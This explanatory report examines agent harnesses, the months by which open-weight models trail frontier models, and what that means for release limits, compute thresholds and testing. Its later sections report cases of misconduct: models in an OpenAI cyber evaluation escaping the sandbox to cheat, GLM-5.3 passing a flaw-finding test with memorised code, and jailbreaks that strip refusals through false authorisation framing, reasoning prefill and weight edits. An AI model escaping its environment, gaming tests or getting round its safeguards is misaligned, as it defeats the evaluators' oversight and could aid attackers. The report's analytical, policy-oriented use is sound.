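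Claude Opus 4.5 solved 12% of the tasks in Cursor and 2% in OpenCode (six tasks versus one). If the two harnesses were equally good, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in nine. This sixfold difference is also the largest among the models that solved at least one task in every harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved three times as many tasks in its best harness as in its worst, and GLM-4.6 solved one and a half times as many.

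The tests didn't run the app either. They only checked the text of each change for signs of the right edits. The sixfold figure comes from a difference of five tasks on a very hard benchmark with unusual grading. On a benchmark where the weaker harness solved 25 of 50 tasks, solving five more would be a 20% increase.

### Who can copy a harness?

Much of what goes into a good harness is public. OpenAI released Codex in April 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets others reuse it in their own products. Willison noted in *openai/codex* that Claude Code, by contrast, wasn't open source. According to Bolin, the Codex repository also records many of the reasons behind its design. DeepSeek has since published its own harness.

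The newsletter writer rickhigh says that Anthropic once released Claude Code's source code by accident, but gives no details. Even without that release, rivals could learn a good deal about Claude Code, because anyone who connects it to a model on their own machine can read the instructions and tool descriptions it sends. Huang and colleagues took inspiration from Claude Code's prompt, tools and context management for the harness they used with their nine models.

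Copying a harness's public code doesn't always reproduce its performance. The ForgeCode harness reached 81.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with Opus 4.6, but the *Meta-Harness* researchers couldn't reproduce this score from the public code and suspect that it relied on unpublished parts. A company can also keep its test cases and records of past failures private, and a rival would need something similar to tailor a harness to the same work. Someone who copies Codex's editing tool for a small model would also still have a model that wasn't trained to use it.

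## How long does a lead in capability last?

A company can't stay ahead for long with a harness that rivals can copy, or replace with one found in a two-day search. A better model is harder to match, because a rival has to train one. Researchers measure the lag between a frontier model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. Most estimates from 2026 are between three and seven months, but they are for the best open-weight models, which are mostly very large. Models that fit on one graphics card are closer to a year behind.

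### How researchers measure the lag

Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It scores 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5, so the frontier had passed Kimi K2.6's level at least five months before Kimi K2.6 was released.

These scores are uncertain, and Kimi's could plausibly be between 148 and 159. Epoch AI therefore counts an open-weight model as level with an older frontier model unless the older one is significantly better. It made this comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average lag of four months. When it required the open-weight model to score strictly higher, the average rose to six months.

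The gap in points, which averaged 8 over the same period, suggests that the stricter estimate is closer to the truth. The index has been rising by about 14 points a year, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), so the frontier takes nearly seven months to gain 8 points.

All these figures measure how long ago the frontier was at the level of the newest open-weight model. Someone with a new lead wants to know how long an open-weight model will take to reach *today's* frontier, and nobody can measure that until it happens. An open-weight model took about four months to match Claude Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits.

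### The latest estimates

The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka tracks how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier, using a fixed version of another combined index so that changes to the index don't distort the comparison. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release. By 3 December 2026 it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release.

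The measured lag can depend as much on the choice of benchmarks as on the choice of model. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind the frontier at its release in July 2024, presumably because it scores the same on his index as GPT-4o, which had come out 71 days earlier. SemiAnalysis averaged four benchmarks and found that no open-weight model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 that December, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

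In cybersecurity, how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier seems to depend on the length of the task. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks. One of the longer attacks has 32 steps, targets a company network, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with the older Opus 4.5. AISI treats the results on long tasks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them than short ones.

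Other organisations tested GLM-5.2 as well, including CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a comparison by Mozilla, which campaigns for open models. Together with PolyWorkBench, the set of office tasks run in four harnesses, these tests give one model very different lags:

| Test of GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Model it roughly matched or beat | Lag |
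|---|---|---|
| PolyWorkBench, each model in its best harness | Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | 2 months or more |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, same harness | Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | 2 months or more |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | almost 7 months |

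The top two lags are minimums because another company's model may have reached the same level before Opus 4.7 did.

By October, GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, says it matches the closed models that led six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count those months back from October, to roughly when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so its lag at release was presumably about two months shorter.

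### Is the lag shrinking?

There is no clear trend in how long a lead lasts. In cybersecurity, AISI found that the lag had narrowed from six to ten months in 2025 to four to seven months. On Epoch AI's general index, the lag widened slightly. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months, and an average gap of about 7 points, from January 2023 to October 2025.

Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's figures for closed models' lead over open models in benchmark scores. The lead fell from 8 percentage points in January 2024 to almost nothing in February 2025, after the release of DeepSeek-R1, then grew to 3.3 points as closed reasoning models improved.

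Mozilla also estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued from the current gap of 4.4 months, open models would catch up in about a year. Forecasts like this have a poor record. Dborin forecast in *Prediction*, a post on the company Doubleword's blog, that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date.

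If progress speeds up, the gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind, fewer than before, "but the months are denser now".

### Smaller models are further behind

Open-weight models can be hard to run. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's set-up for serving it lists at least 64 chips. On the index Mozilla used, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best one that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

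Epoch AI's data give a rough idea of how much time such a gap represents. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters (3 billion active), scored 144.9 in February 2026. OpenAI's o3, released at least ten months earlier, scores 147.3. This agrees with Epoch AI's August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. It also fits the ARC-AGI-2 results, where Qwen3.8-27B without a special harness beat Claude Opus 4.5's score from the year before.

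### What the estimates leave out

Most of these comparisons include only models that the public can use. When a company holds back its strongest model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, the true lag is longer than the measured one. Epoch AI also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public tests.

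A related problem is that models remember code from their training. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used the original code from memory. Remembering the code wouldn't help it find an old flaw that nobody has fixed. Closed models do this too, so it isn't clear whether it makes the lag look longer or shorter than it is.

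Benchmarks also miss much of what people do at work. Epoch AI's staff tested this by giving models tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and grading the results by hand. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). On every task, all six models fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

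Two frontier models tied on the index but differed by 17 points on real work, so an open-weight model that matches last spring's frontier models on the index may not match them on real work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train for them. However, the October round of the test had only 11 tasks. If the November round had a similar number, a few tasks could account for much of the 17-point difference.

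The estimates are also of little use for judging models in harnesses better than the standard one. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models it tested, and says it probably underestimated them slightly. A tailored harness could shorten the lag a great deal on one repetitive job. In the Carnegie Mellon study, a small Gemma 4 model from April 2026 with a tailored harness matched Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February, on budget approvals. That is a two-month lag for a model that fits on one graphics card, though Gemini had only the generic harness.

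### How many months is a harness worth?

One can express a gain from a harness as the time models would normally take to improve by the same amount. A study by Lyptus Research, described by The Decoder, measured the longest cybersecurity tasks that models can handle, based on how long the tasks take humans. Raising GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million to ten million tokens per task increased this length from 3.1 hours to 10.5, or about 1.8 doublings. For frontier models, the length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the gain from the larger budget equaled about ten months of progress.

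That is longer than the 5.7 months by which open models trailed closed ones in the study. A developer could therefore make an open model appear to match frontier models just by giving it more tokens. But GPT-5.3 Codex was also a frontier model, and its users can pay for more tokens too.

The ten-month estimate also depends on the choice of trend. The doubling time measured since 2019 is 9.8 months, which makes the same gain worth 17 months.

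The conversion is even less reliable when progress on a benchmark is uneven. In the custom run in Claude Code, Qwen3.6-27B gained 12.8 points on SWE-bench Verified. The previous model of that size scored only 2.2 points lower in Alibaba's own tests, so at that rate the gain from the harness equals almost six generations of models. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a sister model gained 11 points in one generation, and at that rate 12.8 points equals just over one generation.

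Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, proposed converting gains into training computation instead. Their "compute-equivalent gain" is how many times more training computation a model would need to improve by the same amount. They reviewed published results on tools, prompts, harnesses and similar techniques, and found that most had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. Those results came from models of 2023 and earlier, so the factors may be quite different today.

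If a benchmark score rises by b points with every tenfold increase in training computation, a harness that adds d points has a compute-equivalent gain of

g = 10^(d/b)

Suppose the harness adds 5 points. The gain is a factor of 3.2 if the slope b is 10, a factor of 10 if b is 5, and a factor of 100 if b is 2.5. A small error in the slope therefore changes the result a lot, and the slope is hardest to estimate near the top of a benchmark, where scores level off.

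No amount of training computation can match some gains, such as those from connecting a model to a company's private database. The factor also applies only to the task measured, so Gemma's harness for budget approvals is equivalent to a lot of training computation on that task but none on any other.

### Leaders can use better harnesses too

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) examines what happens to a lead when training gets cheaper. It distinguishes an *access effect*, in which more people can afford a given level of performance, from a *performance effect*, in which everyone, including the leader, can achieve more with the same money.

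Suppose that a model's score rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in computation. A leader with 1,000 units of computation scores 30, and a follower with 10 units scores 10. Then somebody publishes a method that makes each unit ten times as effective, and both adopt it. The follower now scores 20, which used to require 100 units, and the leader scores 40, which nobody could reach before. Both scores have risen by 10 points, so the gap is still 20 points.

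A better harness works in much the same way, since the leader can normally use it too. The gap narrows or widens depending on which model gains more. On the harder GAIA questions, Claude Opus 4.7 gained more than Haiku 4.5, so the performance effect was larger. On budget approvals, Gemini was already close to 100% in the generic harness, while Gemma had plenty of room to improve.

Routine work usually has such a performance ceiling, because once an invoice is correct, a more capable model can't make it more correct. On this kind of work, the access effect eventually lets others match the leader. On harder work, the leader can still use a better harness to get results that nobody else can.

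### A fixed level and the hardest tasks

A lead at a *fixed* level of ability erodes quickly. GPT-4's abilities have long been available from more than one seller, and Mozilla estimates that comparable performance cost about $20 per million tokens three years ago and costs $0.40 now.

A lead on the hardest current tasks can last much longer, because the leader moves on to new ones. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, describes open models as being in "a state of perpetual catch-up", since the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Each lead may last only four months, but a company stays ahead if it keeps gaining new ones. For example, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, but it completed only three of 13 scenarios in Irregular's test of long attacks. That was still the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight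 model.

The value of a few months' lead depends on the work. A mathematical conjecture needs proving only once, so the company that proves it four months before the others gets all the credit. A company that processes invoices loses very little by using a model that is four months behind.

### Where customers spend their money

If cheaper models are good enough for most work, spending should move towards them, and there are signs that it has. The newsletter Big Technology reports figures from Ramp, a company that manages business expenses. Frontier models' share of business spending on AI fell from 53% at the start of August 2026 to 45% at the start of September. Big Technology attributes much of this fall to cheaper models now working well in harnesses, and also mentions routers. Ramp's figures don't separate these causes from improvement in the cheaper models themselves.

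One month of data is weak evidence, especially as this share has risen and fallen before. If frontier models had become 20% cheaper and nobody had changed how they used them, their share of spending would still have fallen from 53% to 47%. Spending shares also understate how much people use cheaper models. GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, while Meta's Muse Spark cost $1.25 and $4.25. If frontier models cost ten times as much per token as other models, 45% of spending would buy only about 8% of the tokens.

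Some companies have switched most of a department to open-weight models at once. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and Codex to Chinese open-weight models and says its coding costs fell by 90%. The software company SAP replaced some of the most expensive models in its products with open-weight ones. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), an investor predicts that open models will eventually handle 95% of companies' requests.

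That could still leave closed models with a lot of revenue. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models, closed models took 96% of the revenue between May and September 2025. Open-weight models were processing nearly a third of the tokens there by late 2025, and eight of the ten most used models were open-weight in August 2026. There is no equally recent figure for revenue.

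Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will spread mainly in repetitive automation, which is also where tailored harnesses help most. It argues that closed models' best chance of a lasting lead is training directly on user feedback, since the companies with the most customers have the most feedback.

Customers who move to cheaper models may still buy from the leading companies. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, says OpenAI and Anthropic's competition comes from other American models, not from Chinese or open ones. The two companies also sell cheaper models themselves. According to OpenAI's figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, GPT-6.2 Sol scored within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on a programming benchmark at about a fifth of the cost. Anthropic recommends Claude Opus 5.5 for most tasks and the more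 expensive Fable 5.2 only for the hardest ones, as thezvi notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

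## What does this mean for rules that restrict frontier models?

If frontier models are only four months ahead of other models in the ability to build cyberattacks, everyone else has only four months to prepare before that ability spreads. Companies and governments have tried to manage such dangers by limiting who can use the strongest models, regulating models that took a lot of computation to train, testing models before release, and discouraging open weights. These policies work best if a dangerous ability stays with a few models for a while, but better harnesses can spread it sooner.

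How much this matters depends on whether causing harm requires a fixed level of ability or the best available. Hacking a hospital that runs ten-year-old software takes the same skill however good the newest models are. But hacking a company that checks its software with the newest model may take a model at least as good.

### Restricted release

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because defenders can fix flaws before new code ships. Attackers could benefit more in the short run, so Anthropic wanted defenders to start securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available.

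Critics replied that the capability was already available. Small open-weight models had recognised the FreeBSD flaw within days. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies had found the open-weight GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws. The critics were largely right about finding flaws, although the models often needed a tester or a harness to direct them to the right code. They were wrong about building exploits, because no open-weight model is known to have come close to Mythos at that task before GLM-5.3 in August.

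Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That puts the open release about 143 days after the Mythos announcement, which leaves very little time to repair software. Anthropic's disclosure process for a flaw can take up to 135 days from the day it tells the developer. For a flaw reported on the day of the Mythos announcement, the full 135 days would have ended about a week before anyone could download GLM-5.3. For flaws reported in May or later, they would have ended after the release.

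By early June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The slow part was now checking the findings, reporting them and repairing the software. A harness that only finds flaws faster adds to this backlog, so defenders benefit most from the months gained if they use them for repairs. Many partners were already using Mythos to write patches.

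Anthropic was then adding about 150 organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare, but estimated that hundreds of thousands would probably need such tools. Restricting a model therefore keeps it from most defenders too. Anthropic also expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and the first similar open-weight model arrived in under three months.

### Adaptation buffers

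Some people want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding models' weights and building in safeguards. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner objects that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls too fast for this approach to work. Work that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later.

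Toner compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become more intrusive and less effective.

Toner proposes treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. They could train the operators of critical infrastructure, build the newest models into common security software, or stockpile protective equipment for an epidemic. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) divides such measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. Toner supports temporarily delaying the spread of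 a capability to lengthen the buffer, and wants better forecasts so that preparation can start earlier.

A better harness can end a buffer with less warning than a new model can, because it improves models that people have already downloaded. The developer of a new model can delay its release, as Z.ai did. Toner acknowledges that new techniques might suddenly make "already-proliferated models much more capable hackers".

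So far, better harnesses have helped smaller models more with finding flaws than with exploiting them. GLM-5.3's jump in exploitation came from further training. Even so, defenders should plan for what today's open-weight models might do in a better harness, since current scores may understate their abilities.

Toner's argument applies only to dangers that need a fixed level of ability. Chip export controls can't stop someone from running eight chips in a basement, but they could limit who can build the clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips that frontier training may require. A better harness doesn't remove the need for such a cluster to train the world's most capable model.

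### Training-compute thresholds

Some laws decide which models need extra oversight by how much computation went into training them. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, as Gradient Flow's *AI Governance at the Crossroads* notes. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that this total includes later fine-tuning. Under SB 53, developers with annual revenue above $500 million fall into a separate category and must also publish a safety framework.

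A common rule of thumb estimates the computation used in training as

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

GLM-5.2 has 40 billion active parameters. Training a model of that size on 30 trillion tokens would take about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds. The model would have to train on more than 400 trillion tokens to cross California's. Further training would add to the total, but a model could still fall below the thresholds and be very capable even without a better harness.

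*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) examines what happens when developers put more computation into running models instead of training them. A model below a rule's training-compute threshold could then perform like one above it. Neither longer reasoning nor a better harness adds to its training compute. Developers can also use a model's long reasoning to train a better model of similar size.

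*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tested the first of these concerns on published benchmark results. To score 70% on the GPQA science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. That is 14 times as many, although the article reports 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times.

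If each tenfold cut in training compute requires 14 times as many tokens, a thousandfold cut would require about 3,000 times as many, but scores level off long before that. The larger model also gained more from each extra token on harder benchmarks, so having a smaller model think for longer is a poor way to get around a threshold on the tasks that matter most.

But Ruiloba Portilla measured how much models gain from generating more tokens, and a harness can also add tools, checks and knowledge of the task. On a narrow task, these additions could raise a model's performance well above what its training computation suggests.

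Defenders of thresholds reply that a threshold only selects which models to examine. Developers can estimate training computation before training starts, and a regulator can't examine every model closely. In the EU, a model above the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. The developer can contest that presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. In California, a state agency reports to the legislature each year on whether to change the law's scope, according to a California Assembly analysis.

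This is a good reply when crossing the line triggers an examination, as long as regulators can also examine models below it. It is much weaker when the line determines what is allowed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A good harness around a model just under that line could defeat the purpose of the ban. The proposal partly addresses this by requiring approval and oversight for runs above 10²².

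A threshold also works better for tracking the frontier than for identifying models with a fixed ability. If the worry is models that can build browser exploits, better training methods will eventually put such models far below any threshold set today.

### Testing before release

A company tests a model in the harnesses it has at the time, but users may have much better ones a year later. Semgrep's tests showed that the same model can find several times as many flaws in one harness as in another, so a weak harness can make a dangerous model look safe.

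One remedy is to test with a strong harness and a generous budget. AISI gave models five attempts at each short cyber task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It then repeated the test with 50 million tokens on a larger set of tasks, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed models.

AISI's longer tests are harder to interpret. When GLM-5.2 stalled partway through a simulated attack, AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the security skill for the next step or had trouble sustaining a long plan. A harness is more likely to fix a planning problem than a lack of skill, so testers should try supplying a plan before concluding that the model can't do the task.

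Strong tests carry their own risks. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in which models broke out of the test environment and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The models obtained information there that helped them cheat on the test.

Evaluators can also leave a safety margin. In the Lyptus Research study, a larger token budget let GPT-5.3 Codex handle tasks 3.4 times as long. If later harnesses might bring a similar gain, a company that considers a model dangerous once it can carry out attacks that take an expert 20 hours should act when its tests show about 6 hours. Nobody knows the right factor in advance, and too large a margin would restrict harmless models. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so its results may already overstate what a model could do to a well-defended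 target.

A margin matters most for models near a capability threshold. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.2-Codex was very capable in cybersecurity but below its "High" threshold, and expected models to cross it soon. A better harness might move a model like that over the threshold without further training.

For this reason, some companies also retest models. Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computation, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed to retest after every sixfold increase or three months of fine-tuning progress, using tests designed to give warning before a model became dangerous. A fixed schedule is sensible because harness gains are hard to predict.

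But re-testing is useful only if the developer can act on the result. A company that hosts its model can add safeguards or withdraw access, but it can't do either once it has published the weights. Its original margin then has to cover every harness people might build for as long as they use the model.

### Open-weight models

The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards in 2026. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cybersecurity benchmark on it. SaferAI puts GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in ability, though Opus's refusals left the cybersecurity comparison with it incomplete.

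CAISI found that GLM-5.2 helped with building exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. It appeared to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) better than other Chinese open-weight models, but even good resistance offers little protection once people can run a model on their own machines and modify it.

Anthropic's tests show how easily GLM-5.3's refusals can be bypassed. Kumari reports that the model refused a direct malicious request, but helped 64% of the time when the researchers called the request an authorised security exercise. The rate rose to 92% when they wrote the start of the model's reasoning for it, and to 100% when they altered its parameters to remove refusals. Within days of the model's release, several developers had published versions altered in this way.

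People can get around closed models' safeguards too. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the developers of those models can respond with fixes. Other companies sell filters for open-weight models, but an attacker can leave the filters out of the harness.

Open weights also have large benefits. AISI notes that organisations can keep their data private, adapt the model and rely on a version that no provider can change or withdraw, and that some safety research requires access to the weights. Open-weight models also put downward pressure on prices. AISI paid about $85 to run a simulated attack using 100 million tokens with Claude Opus, and estimates that it would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At such prices, defenders can afford many more tests, but attackers can also afford many more attempts.

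When OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Delangue's argument fits organisations with skilled security staff, but many have none, and Papadatos's objection applies to them.

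As a compromise, Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 with vetted security partners for two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for their most capable cybersecurity models. Two weeks is long enough to start urgent repairs but far too short for most of the preparation Toner describes.

According to The Next Web, a voluntary White House framework for reviewing frontier models' cyber risks reportedly didn't cover open models at the time. Restricting only closed models does little to stop attacks that GLM-5.3 can already carry out, but it can still limit attacks that need a stronger model. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10 long attacks in Irregular's tests, compared with GLM-5.3's three of 13, although the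 tests weren't identical.
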